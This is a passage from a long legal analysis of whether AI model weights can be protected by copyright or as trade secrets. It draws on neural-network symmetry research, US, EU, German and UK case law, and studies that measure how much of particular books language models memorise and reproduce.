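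*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) states the general rule in matrix notation. Let W be the matrix of weights going into a layer, b the layer's biases and V the matrix of weights coming out of it. If a matrix P reorders the layer's units, then PW, Pb and VPᵀ give the same outputs as W, b and V. Pᵀ rearranges the outgoing weights to match the new order, so the changes cancel.

Two units have two possible orders, and four units have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A layer of 4,096 units has 4,096 factorial possible orders, which is about 10 to the power 13,020. The total for a network is the product of the numbers for its layers. For ResNet50, a widely used image-recognition network, Ainsworth and colleagues give a total of 10 to the power 55,109. By comparison, their upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is 10 to the power 82.

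The numbers in the file can also change, not just their order. Doubling unit A's incoming weights to 1 and 2 doubles its total to 4. Halving its outgoing weight to 1.5 cancels this out, since 1.5 × 4 equals the original 3 × 2. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that any positive factor works if the unit's response scales in proportion to its total, as it does here.

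Language models also have alternative sets of weights that produce the same outputs. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) confirms that units in a transformer's feedforward layers can be reordered without changing the result. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) adds that whole attention heads can be reordered too, and that multiplying one set of attention weights by certain matrices has no net effect if another set is multiplied by their inverses.

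### What the alternatives prove

In *Franklin*, the result depended on how broadly a court defined the program's idea. Model weights pass the test under a broad or a narrow definition, because different weights can express the same idea. If the idea is a chatbot that answers questions in English, many companies have trained models that do this with other weights. If the idea is the exact calculation that one model performs, reordering its neurons or rescaling its weights can produce different weights that perform the same calculation.

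This partly answers the argument in the Wolters Kluwer post that merger is an obstacle because each weight can be expressed only as a number. With the other weights fixed, replacing unit A's 0.5 with another number would usually change what the model does, so the 0.5 resembles the 6502's only code for adding a literal number. But it doesn't follow that merger applies to the whole file, just as it doesn't follow for a long program made of such codes.

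A judge could still doubt that a reordered file is a real alternative. The Third Circuit took its test from a 1926 decision about ideas that people can express "in a plurality of totally different manners". Listing the same units in another order is more like re-sorting a price list than expressing an idea in a totally different manner.

Separate training runs seem to offer better alternatives, but the resulting models can be more alike than they look. Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of models from different random starting values, with the data in different orders. They reordered the units of one model to line up with those of the other, then mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions. For ResNet models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the mixtures worked about as well as the originals. Much of the difference between the files was therefore in the order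 of the units. The method worked less well on ImageNet, a much larger set of images, and the researchers also constructed a case in which no reordering helps.

Even genuine alternatives prove little about copyright if nobody chose between them. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, which of the equivalent versions a training run reaches is "determined only by random seed", the number that starts the random number generator. A dealer isn't the author of a shuffled pack's order, even though about 10 to the power 68 orders are possible. *Franklin*'s test doesn't address this problem because it assumes a human author.

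### From Whelan to Altai

Three years after *Franklin*, the Third Circuit extended copyright protection beyond a program's literal code in *Whelan Associates Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory, Inc.* (1986). The defendants' program for running a dental laboratory was not a direct transliteration of the original code, but the court still found infringement. It treated the program's purpose as the idea and everything unnecessary to that purpose, including the program's structure, as expression.

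*Whelan* would be an excellent precedent for an AI developer if authorship were not an issue. No particular weight is necessary for answering questions in English, so all the weights would count as expression. But the rule is so generous that almost any functional design would qualify, as long as someone could have designed it differently.

The Second Circuit rejected *Whelan*'s approach in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992). Digital Law Online's *Abstraction, Filtration, Comparison* explains that Computer Associates' ADAPTER program handled the differences between IBM's mainframe operating systems. A Computer Associates employee left for Altai, a competitor, and code from ADAPTER ended up in Altai's OSCAR 3.4. Altai then had programmers with no access to ADAPTER write a replacement, OSCAR 3.5.

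The trial judge awarded Computer Associates $364,444 for OSCAR 3.4 but found that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. Altai abandoned its appeal against the award. The Second Circuit therefore developed its test while considering OSCAR 3.5, the rewritten program, which resembled ADAPTER only in structure and function.

Under this test, a court first breaks the program into levels of abstraction, from individual instructions up to its general purpose. At each level, it then filters out whatever copyright does not protect, including elements dictated by efficiency, hardware, industry standards or compatibility with other software. Finally, it compares what remains with the defendant's program. The court in *Franklin* had dismissed compatibility as a commercial objective, so Franklin's argument about entry points would have had a better chance in 1992.

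A court that filtered a weights file in this way would probably have little left. Training sets the weights to values that reduce the model's error, so most of what they contribute looks dictated by efficiency. Efficiency leaves some choices open, including the order and scale of the units, but those come from chance. A developer's best candidate for surviving the filter is a deliberate trait that efficiency doesn't require, such as a chatbot's unusually whimsical manner. But the developer would have to show that the trait is expression and not just a style, and would have to find it in the weights.

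### Menus and interfaces

*Lotus v. Borland* (1995) was less favourable to software owners than *Altai*. Borland had copied the menu commands of Lotus's spreadsheet so that customers could keep using macros, small programs built from those commands. The First Circuit held that the menu was a method of operation. It accepted that Lotus had made some expressive choices in naming the commands, but considered them irrelevant because people needed the commands to operate the program. The Supreme Court split evenly in 1996, which left the decision in place.

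This reasoning does not apply neatly to weights. People operate a chatbot by typing into it, and most never see its weights file. The commands in *Lotus* are more like the format in which software sends a question to a model. The code underneath the menus is a better comparison for weights, and the First Circuit took no position on it. But one of its judges, Boudin, remarked that section 102(b), "taken literally", might seem to exclude most computer programs. If a court accepted that reading, weights would have no better claim to copyright than programs.

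*Google v. Oracle* (2021) concerned declarations, the lines of Java code that name subroutines and list their inputs. Google copied thousands of these lines for its Android phones so that Java programmers could use names they already knew, but it wrote its own implementing code, the instructions that carry out each task. In 2014, the Federal Circuit held that copyright covered the declarations, relying largely on the "unlimited options" Oracle's programmers had when they wrote them. This is close to *Franklin*'s reasoning about alternatives.

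The Supreme Court assumed "purely for argument's sake" that copyright covered the declarations and held that Google's copying was fair use, without deciding whether that reasoning was right. Justice Breyer wrote that the declarations were further from the core of copyright than most programs, such as the implementing code. A developer could compare weights to implementing code because they determine a model's output, but Breyer was contrasting two kinds of text that programmers had written.

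*SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2023) may matter most in practice. World Programming sold software that could run programs written in SAS's language. In an earlier case between the companies, a federal court in North Carolina had treated the language as an unprotected idea. In the later case, the trial judge made SAS identify the protected elements of its software before anyone compared the two products. SAS didn't do this adequately and lost, and a divided Federal Circuit affirmed. Duan cites the case as evidence that the judges still disagree about which precedent to follow.

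An AI developer would find a hearing of this kind very difficult, because the developer would have to say which of its billions of weights were expression and explain why. SAS could at least point to features that people had designed, such as the layout of its reports.

### Copying the whole file

Borland, Google and World Programming wrote most of their own code, and Altai lost on the version of its program that contained code from ADAPTER. These cases therefore give weaker support to someone who copies an entire weights file, as Franklin copied Apple's programs.

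Even strong critics of software copyright have generally accepted some protection against copying of this kind. In the 1994 *Manifesto Concerning the Legal Protection of Computer Programs*, which Duan describes, Pamela Samuelson and three co-authors argued that a program's value lies in its behaviour and that copyright is the wrong way to protect it. They found unprotectable material at "virtually all levels of abstraction above the literal text". Their argument still left room to protect the text itself, which is what someone takes by copying a whole program.

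A judge's task is also easier when someone has copied an entire program. Duan points out that anyone who does so must have copied any expression the program contains, even if nobody has identified it. This explains how courts could rule against people who copied whole programs even though the courts had not agreed on what copyright protects in them.

But the shortcut works only if a judge can assume that the file contains some expression. That assumption is safe for programs written by Apple's staff, but the developer of a trained model has to prove that its weights contain expression.

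### The European rule on technical function

EU law has a rule similar to *Altai*'s filter. In *BSA* (C-393/09), a 2010 case about the graphical interfaces of computer programs, the EU's Court of Justice held that components are not original if their expression is "dictated by their technical function". The Wolters Kluwer post applies this rule to weights and describes it as a harder obstacle for developers than the question of who controls training.

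The post is persuasive only on a broad reading of "dictated". If the word means that only one form will work, the swapped units are a counterexample, because function does not dictate their order. If it means that technical considerations explain each choice, the rule excludes most of what training does from copyright. The remaining details, such as the order of the units, would not be protected either, because EU copyright requires the author's own intellectual creation and a random seed doesn't provide one.

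### Duan's communicative elements

Duan thinks courts have struggled with software because they accept three statements that cannot all be true: copyright covers computer code, it does not cover methods of operation, and computer code is nothing more than a method of operating a computer. Some judges have responded by reading section 102(b) narrowly, and others by allowing software only very thin protection. Duan instead rejects the third statement, because code also contains material that has no effect on the computer.

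The material Duan calls communicative elements includes comments, spacing, the names of variables used only inside one subroutine, and the order in which a programmer lists subroutines. In one example, he takes a formula for a cylinder's volume and renames the height and radius "jelly" and "airplane". The computer gives the same answer, but a person would find the formula baffling. Programmers care a great deal about such choices, and Duan cites their style guides and a long-running dispute over the "goto" command as evidence.

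Under his strict test for a method of operation, an element is operational if it affects the program's output, the order of its instructions or the contents of memory, even if the programmer chose it creatively. For example, dividing a task into several subroutines can make a program easier to read, but it also makes the processor jump from one place to another, so copyright doesn't cover the division. Names that other programs use to call a subroutine are also operational, because changing them would produce an error.

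Under this test, it doesn't matter whether someone could have written a different program. Duan relies on *Baker v. Selden*, in which the Supreme Court left everyone free to use the unusual layout of Selden's accounting forms, even though bookkeepers had plenty of others to choose from. Duan therefore thinks the *Franklin* court gave too little weight to *Baker*. That seems right about the court's use of alternatives, although the court did say that it was protecting only Apple's instructions and not the method they carried out.

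### What survives in object code

Duan expects his theory to change little in practice, and says object code will "probably" keep its protection. A compiler discards comments, but other communicative elements can survive. The subroutines may stay in roughly the order the programmer gave them. Some compilers also save variable names to help with debugging, and a program may contain text or pictures. One of these alone would not usually be enough, so the owner would need to show that someone had copied a substantial combination of them.

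Duan does not go through Apple's programs individually, but his test seems to give them less protection than he suggests. Moving the entry points in Autostart ROM would have caused errors in applications, so by Duan's reasoning their positions were operational. Programmers could order the routines more freely in a small utility such as Copy, but they had fewer to arrange. Huston's name was communicative, but a name is too short for copyright.

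The theory also bases protection on things that a copier can often remove. Duan himself raises this objection about comments, which free software tools can strip from source code. A copier could also shuffle the subroutines in object code and delete the leftover variable names. If the theory is right, the resulting program would do everything the original did and infringe very little. Many judges would be reluctant to accept that, because Congress amended the statute in 1980 on the advice of a commission worried about cheap copying.

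### What the theory would mean for weights

Duan doesn't discuss copyright in model weights, so applying his test to them requires inference. Under the test, the value of a weight seems clearly to be a method of operation, because it ordinarily affects the model's output. This would be true even if an engineer had chosen the value creatively, so a developer could prove authorship and still lose the copyright claim.

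Tracr compiles a human-written program into model weights, so authorship is not the obstacle to copyright in those weights. But under Duan's theory, the owner would also have to find communicative elements in the compiled file. Compilation would have removed the programmer's comments and spacing, and nearly everything left would be numbers that affect the output.

The order of the hidden units is harder to classify. It seems to resemble the order of subroutines, which Duan considers communicative. But he also counts (a + b) + c as operationally different from a + (b + c), even though the two are mathematically equal, because the computer performs the additions in a different order. Swapping two hidden units also changes the order of additions without changing the mathematical result, so a strict reading of the test would make their order operational too.

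The choice between these readings rarely matters for trained weights, because Duan also requires that a communicative element be intended to affect a human reader's understanding or experience. The order of hidden units comes from the random seed, so nobody arranges them for readers.

A weights file may also contain a little ordinary text. Many formats give each matrix a name, which the inference software uses to find the matrix, so these names are operational, like the names of subroutines. Some formats have room for notes, such as a description of the model. Those would be communicative, but someone copying the file could delete them without affecting the model.

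A developer could deliberately put expression into the order of the units by sorting a layer's units by the size of one of their weights, then rearranging them to encode a message. A layer of 4,096 units could store about 5,400 characters this way, enough for an original poem or a short essay. With 256 possible values per character, a text of that length has roughly 10 to the power 13,004 possible versions, which is fewer than the number of ways to order the units. On the more generous reading of Duan's test, anyone who copied the file would also copy that text.

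The copyright would cover only the text, though, and a court might well refuse to let a developer use a hidden poem to control the model that contains it. A copier could also erase the poem by shuffling the units. The developer could still show where the weights came from, because the fastest method of Ainsworth and colleagues lines up the units of two separately trained models within seconds, and a shuffled copy should be even easier to match to its original. But on Duan's theory, the shuffled copy would not infringe.

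## What if the weights contain copies of the training works?

Authors, music societies and photo agencies can use part of *Franklin*'s reasoning against AI developers. Under the US statute, a copy is an object from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". The Third Circuit relied on those words when it held that a ROM contained Apple's programs. If a computer can get a novel out of a weights file, the file is arguably a copy of the novel under the same definition. A developer would then be distributing copies of other people's books whenever it released its model, and its claim to copyright in the weights would be weaker.

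### How training can store a text

The one-weight model from earlier shows this on a small scale. With two training examples, an input of 2 with a target of 3 and an input of 1 with a target of 2, its weight settles at 1.6. Its outputs are then 3.2 and 1.6, so it reproduces neither target. If the data contain the first example nine times and the second only once, the weight settles near 1.51, and the output for an input of 2 is 3.03. The model has almost memorised the repeated example, but its output for the other one is further from the target than before.

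A large model has billions of weights and can store far more of its training text than a small one. Repetition also increases memorisation. Famous books and passages appear many times on the internet, and developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training.

*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets a model to generate a near-exact copy of a training work, and from regurgitation, in which the model generates one whatever the user intended. Grimmelmann adds on his website, The Laboratorium (2024), that memorisation happens during training and that regurgitation is only a symptom of it. On this view, a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it in the legal sense before anyone types a prompt.

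### Measuring how much of a book a model holds

Most earlier studies measured how much of its training data a model memorises on average, which is of little use to a court deciding about a particular book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for memorisation of 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The researchers drew half of the 200 at random and picked the rest, which included popular titles, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

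The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, taking a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) at every step. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the 50 individual tokens, so if the model gives each correct token a 90 per cent chance, the whole continuation has a chance of 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the chance was at least 0.1 per cent, which is high for 50 exact tokens in a row.

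To check that the method detected memorization rather than good guesses, the researchers ran it on books that the models could not have been trained on. For a novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1, only the standard copyright notice and some popular quotations came close to the threshold. Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, reproduced only famous lines from one of the Books3 titles, such as verses from the King James Bible.

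The results varied enormously. Here is how much of two novels lay in passages that each model would continue correctly at least once in a hundred attempts:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models were trained on both books. At the 0.1 per cent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96.3 per cent of *Harry Potter* and essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*, but less than 2 per cent of most of the 200 books. Longer prompts can reveal more. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

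In these tests, the tester supplies half of the text, so the tests alone do not show that anyone could get a whole book out of a model. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from its opening text, "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program, about 100 lines of standard code, had Llama 3.1 70B write 50 tokens at a time and fed the model's own text back to it as the next prompt. It used beam search, a method that tracks several likely continuations at once and always gives the same result. The researchers intervened mainly by inserting the next chapter heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter.

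The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical, and most of the differences were in formatting. The researchers call this an extreme case. But *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers also extracted four whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed-weight model from Anthropic. Two of them, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, were still in copyright in the United States.

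### Is a recoverable text a copy?

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that getting a copyrighted text out of a model does not by itself show that the model holds a copy, because the user's own decisions help to produce the output. That is a good reason to ask who is responsible for the output, but it is less persuasive about where the text came from, at least for *Harry Potter*. If a user types three words and a letter and gets back 304 pages, the rest of the text must have come from the weights.

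Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the *Harry Potter* study, told The Atlantic for *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) that a model might contain a copy of a book or might instead contain "a set of instructions" for creating one on request. Justice Deane drew a similar distinction in the Australian Apple case when he compared source code to a recipe. But a compressed file is also, in a sense, a set of instructions for rebuilding a document, and few would deny that it contains the document.

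A ROM is still a much easier case than a weights file. Every byte of Autostart ROM had an address, and anyone who read the chip got the same bytes. Nobody can point to the weights that hold the third chapter of *Harry Potter*, and those weights also help the model write about other things. But the US definition of a copy doesn't require the work to have a separate place in the object.

The harder problem is how much effort a court should allow in extracting a work from the weights. A user can make almost any chatbot output a poem by pasting it in and asking for it back, but that proves nothing about the weights. The evidence is less clear when a model reproduces a passage once in a thousand attempts and nothing shows which attempt is correct. Cooper and colleagues treat that rate as scientific evidence of memorisation, but say copyright law may need a different standard. They would more readily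 hold the developer responsible if simple prompts produce infringing text, and the user responsible if it takes hundreds or thousands of prompts.

The newsletter Writers Bloc describes a further proposal from researchers on the project that courts judge models by their outputs rather than by what their weights may contain. Ideally, Congress would rewrite the statute so that copyright applied only when a work reached a human audience. Without a new statute, courts could treat copies that nobody can extract as too trivial to count, like a painting visible for a second in the background of a film. They could also draw on streaming cases, in which very brief internal copies did not count.

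The proposal makes practical sense, since a book that nobody can get out of a model cannot replace a sale. Some of the researchers work with large technology companies, as Writers Bloc points out, and Lemley has represented Meta and Stability AI in copyright cases, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The legal support for the proposal is mixed. The comparison with the painting is reasonable, but the one with streaming is poor, because a streaming buffer holds data for a moment and a weights file can stay on a disk for years. *Franklin* is also a problem for a test based on how easily a work can be extracted, because the Third Circuit protected Apple's programs even though the trial judge had thought that only an expert with a microscope and patience could read the chips.

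The U.S. Copyright Office took a position close to Cooper and Grimmelmann's in its May 2025 pre-publication report on generative AI training. The Office said that whether weights infringe the rights to reproduce and adapt a work depends on whether the model has retained or memorised substantial protected expression from it. If it has, people who copy the weights could also infringe, even if they had no part in the training. The report does not bind courts.

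American judges have mostly considered the issue early in a case, without measurements of this kind. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors including Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, the judge in 2023 called it "nonsensical" to treat the Llama models themselves as adaptations of the plaintiffs' books. The table supports his view for *Sandman Slim*, but it would have been harder to defend for *Harry Potter*. In *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2024), another federal judge in California let artists pursue a claim that an image model contained their works, even though it might contain them only as mathematical representations.

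### Two rulings in Munich

The Munich Regional Court in Germany went further on 11 November 2025, when it ruled largely for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, in its case against OpenAI. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the case concerned nine German song lyrics, and that the court found that the models had memorised them and that ChatGPT had reproduced them in its answers. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and that users are responsible for what they prompt. The court replied that simple prompts do not shift liability to the user.

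The court's reasoning about storage is close to *Franklin*'s. EU law gives authors control over reproduction by any means and in any form, so the judges found that the model reproduced the lyrics even though they existed in it only as probabilities, because people could perceive them with technical help. The judges compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers and concluded that texts of that length and complexity could not have matched by chance.

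The same court decided *GEMA v. Suno*, case 42 O 763/25, on 31 July 2026. Suno, an American company, generates songs from text prompts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the case involved six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Forever Young", and Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. Relatively simple prompts led the model to output them. The court held that storing the songs in the model was a reproduction, and that the EU exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying for automated analysis, did not cover it.

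Suno trained its model in the United States, but Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that copies of the model on German servers still infringed German law. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* adds that the German court found that the training itself breached US law. An American court would not have to accept that finding.

OpenAI has appealed the ruling against it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and CMS reported that the Suno judgment was not yet final. Both rulings came from the same regional court, so they are weaker evidence of agreement among German judges than rulings from two different courts would be.

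### Getty Images in London

A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained partly on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It kept a claim that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported.

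Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that claim. She found that the weights were not an infringing copy and did not store one, and described them as purely the product of patterns and features learnt in training (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026).

This passage, which developers often cite, carries less weight than it seems to. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never said the model stored its pictures. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. The judge therefore had no dispute about memorisation to resolve, whereas in the Munich case the chatbot had reproduced the lyrics almost intact. The two courts disagree less about what a model contains than the headlines imply. An English judge who saw the copy of *Harry Potter* that Cooper and colleagues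 extracted from a model might well find that the model's weights stored the book.

Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty argues an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal accepts this, weights could infringe in the UK because of how the developer made them, even if they contain no copies of the training works.

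| Decision | Material | Evidence of storage | Result for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025) | Nine song lyrics | Simple prompts brought the lyrics out | They contain reproductions |
| *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) | Six musical works | Relatively simple prompts brought the songs out | They contain reproductions |
| *Getty v. Stability AI* (2025) | Photographs | Getty did not argue storage | Not an infringing copy |

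### Section 103(a) and unlawful material

If the weights contain copies of the training works, they may infringe someone else's copyright. Under section 103(a) of the US copyright statute, those copies can also reduce the developer's own copyright in the weights. The section allows copyright in compilations and in derivative works, which adapt earlier works. But when a work uses earlier copyrighted material, protection does not extend to "any part of the work in which such material has been used unlawfully".

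The 1976 House report gives two examples. Someone who translates a novel without permission gets no copyright in the translation, because every sentence of it is based on the novel. But the owner of a poetry anthology can still sue someone who copies the whole book, even if one poem was included without permission, because that poem is easy to separate from the rest.

In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a writer who had outlined a fourth *Rocky* film, using the existing characters without a licence, claimed that Sylvester Stallone had copied the outline. A federal court in California held that no part of the outline was protected, because the borrowed characters were central to all of it.

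A weights file fits neither of the House report's examples neatly. If Llama 3.1 70B holds *Harry Potter*, the book is a tiny fraction of what the model has learned, like one poem in an anthology. But nobody can remove the book by deleting a particular set of numbers, because its text is spread across weights that the model also uses for other things. A court that looked at quantity would leave the copyright in most of the file intact, but one that required the copied part to be separable might deny copyright to the whole file, which would be harsh if the model had memorised only a handful of books.

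The section applies only if the use was unlawful, so it doesn't cover a developer who had a licence or whose copying was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. By the time of the *Harry Potter* study, two federal trial courts had held that training a language model can be fair use, though with significant limits. Cooper and colleagues warn that the analysis may be different for the model itself. If a model contains a copy of a book but produces only non-infringing output, its developer has a strong fair use argument. That argument is weaker for a company that releases the weights, because the model is then the product.

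### What Thomson Reuters v. Ross decided

The Third Circuit, which decided *Franklin*, was also the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote the opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, filed on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. ROSS had contractors write about 25,000 memos, many with questions based on Westlaw headnotes, and used the memos to train a competing search engine.

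The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair. ROSS pointed out that its users never saw a headnote, only passages from public court opinions. The judges thought that training on the headnotes was "arguably" a slightly different use from displaying them, but that ROSS and Westlaw still had the same purpose of helping people find relevant law. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Brinsa (2026) highlights how the court distinguished the earlier software cases ROSS relied on, including *Google v. Oracle*. Those cases allowed copying that was necessary to reach unprotected functions. ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was quicker.

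The ruling does not establish that a trained model is a copy of its training data. The trial court sent only two questions to the appeals court: whether the material was original and whether the use was fair. The copying at issue happened when the contractors wrote the memos, and ROSS did not contest it on appeal. ROSS's system also generated no text, so the case has no equivalent of the regenerated *Harry Potter*.

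*Ross* matters more for section 103(a), because it shows that a court can find training unlawful even when the product never displays the material. It is doubtful that unlawful training alone would cause a developer to lose its copyright. The section removes protection from parts of a work that use the earlier material, so if no trace of the headnotes survived in the weights, the developer could argue that no such part exists. It would have difficulty arguing this if it also claimed copyright in the weights as a collection of its training texts, because that claim depends on the weights containing the texts.

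### The developer's dilemma

Several arguments for copyright in weights, such as that they are a compilation of the dataset or a compressed version of the texts, work only if the weights contain recognisable protected expression from the training data. If a developer makes one of these arguments and other people own the texts, those owners can quote it in their own lawsuits.

The same company is usually arguing the reverse in the training cases, where defendants say that their models contain only statistical correlations and copy no particular work. A company could consistently argue that the weights preserve its selection of texts but not the texts themselves, just as a list of books records a selection without copying any book. But a weights file contains no such list, and the obvious way to show that a text was in the dataset is to get the model to reproduce it.

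The available evidence also helps authors much more than developers. An author needs to show that the model holds a substantial part of one book, while a developer claiming copyright in a compilation has to show that its whole selection is recognisable. Cooper and colleagues could extract only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen Books3 passages from Llama 3.1 70B. That much memorisation is enough to expose Meta to a claim over *Harry Potter*, but it gives hardly any indication of which 200,000 books were in the collection.

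A developer that trains only on its own texts, licensed texts or works out of copyright avoids most of this problem, although its compilation may be just as hard to find in the weights. A developer could instead claim the weights as a computer program, because that theory doesn't require any training text to survive in the weights. It would then again have to prove that someone wrote the program. It could also admit that the weights contain some books and argue fair use, but that defense is riskier after *Ross* for a company whose product competes with the works it trained on.

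The dilemma is worst for developers of open-weight models. They have the most to gain from copyright because they have given up secrecy, but they also let anyone download the model file. Cooper and colleagues suppose, conservatively, that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If the file is a copy of *Harry Potter*, the downloads would be a million potentially infringing copies of the book. US courts can award up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringed work and can order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones. They suggest that lawmakers may want to protect developers of open models, though perhaps not those who knew their training choices would greatly increase memorisation.

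## When are model weights a trade secret?

A developer that keeps its weights on its own computers can turn to trade secret law, which requires secrecy, value and reasonable protective measures, but not an author. Nobody chose the weight of 1.3 in the first toy model, but this law would treat it the same as a formula that a chemist had written down. Being hard to read and purely functional doesn't disqualify weights either.

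Model weights have few alternatives to trade secret protection. Chambers considers copyright protection unlikely, and patent protection also unlikely because bare numbers fall outside the categories of invention that patent law recognises. In the Law360 article *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, attorneys said AI companies are suing over trade secrets partly because they have few other intellectual property protections.

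### A closed model under the statute

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court if the secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. A chatbot sold over the internet clearly qualifies. Most states have similar statutes. The federal definition of a trade secret, in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), applies to both criminal prosecutions and private lawsuits.

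Until 2016, whether information counted as secret depended on what "the public" knew or could readily find out. The test now refers to people who could profit from the information, so a developer has to consider what rival AI companies know or could readily find out, not just what ordinary users know.

A very small model would fail this test. Suppose a company charges for access to the one-weight model, whose trained weight is 1.5. A customer who sends in 2 gets back 3 and can divide 3 by 2 to find the weight. The two-weight model takes two queries, because inputs of 1 and 0 reveal the first weight and inputs of 0 and 1 reveal the second.

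The weights of a large model are far harder to work out, since each answer depends on a huge number of them at once. No number of questions would reveal the order of the hidden units, because swapping two of them changes the file but not the answers. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* quotes the law professor Tabrez Ebrahim, who describes AI-based inventions as "even more difficult to reverse engineer" than traditional software. A customer can train an imitation on the answers, but it will have different weights.

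A model's answers can nevertheless reveal some of what its weights store. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes an experiment in which researchers trained three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of books that were not part of this extra training. Such extraction is a serious problem for anyone whose confidential documents ended up in the training data, but it does much less damage to the developer's secret because someone who extracts a novel still doesn't have the weights.

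The value of the information must come from its secrecy. According to Beck Reed Riden, the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the statute, and GPT-5 reportedly cost more than $2 billion to develop. A rival with the file could offer the same model without spending that money. But the cost of training is only indirect evidence of value. If a free open-weight model does everything an old closed model can, few competitors would pay for the old model's weights, and a court could find that the weights no longer gain much value from secrecy.

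### Who may see the file

Weights can be secret in the legal sense even though some people have to handle them, as long as those people owe the developer a duty of confidence and the developer limits who they are. Customers of a closed model receive only its answers, but the engineers who train and run it need access to the weights, and so may a cloud company that stores the file and outside specialists who test its security.

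Chambers lists the measures that owners typically combine: tiered access, encryption, monitoring for unauthorised extraction, restricted repositories, procedures for staff who join or leave, and contracts. The statute requires only reasonable measures, so a successful theft does not prove that the owner was careless. A developer that let every employee keep an unencrypted copy on a laptop would have a much weaker case.

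The statute also counts a licensee of a trade secret as an owner. A cloud company licensed to run the model might therefore be able to bring its own suit against a thief, even though it had no part in training the model.

Improper means include hacking the server, bribing a technician at the cloud company, and persuading an employee to break a promise of secrecy. Someone who acquires a file knowing it was obtained in one of these ways can be liable even if they never run the model.

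Employees' memories cause problems in many trade secret cases. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, says that information an employee has memorised can be a trade secret, but personal skills can't. This distinction is hard to apply to training methods. An engineer who has seen which data mixtures work well will remember them in the next job, and it may be impossible to say whether that knowledge is a trade secret or part of the engineer's skill.

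If a former employee has a model's weights, somebody copied the file, because it is too large to memorize. Reading out 70 billion numbers at one per second would take more than 2,200 years.

Weights are also easy to identify. A plaintiff has to describe its trade secret with sufficient particularity, and a developer can name the file and give its hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the contents. It can claim all the weights together, whereas in a copyright case it might have to say which of them were expression. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Appellate Courts Continue to Require That Trade Secrets Be Defined* explains that the Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara v. Ruifeng* (2025) that sufficient particularity under the federal statute is a factual issue, best resolved after the parties have exchanged evidence.

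The law professor John Villasenor warns that a company cannot simply say of an algorithm that "whatever it is doing, it is our trade secret". This is a good objection to a vague claim over a method, but it has less force against a claim over a particular file of weights, because the developer can identify the weights exactly without knowing how they work.

### Secrets inside a program on sale

Software companies have long sold programs as object code and kept the source code secret. Buyers can run the program without seeing the programmers' comments, variable names or design notes. Companies give the source code only to people who promise to keep it confidential, and their licences may forbid customers to reverse-engineer the program.

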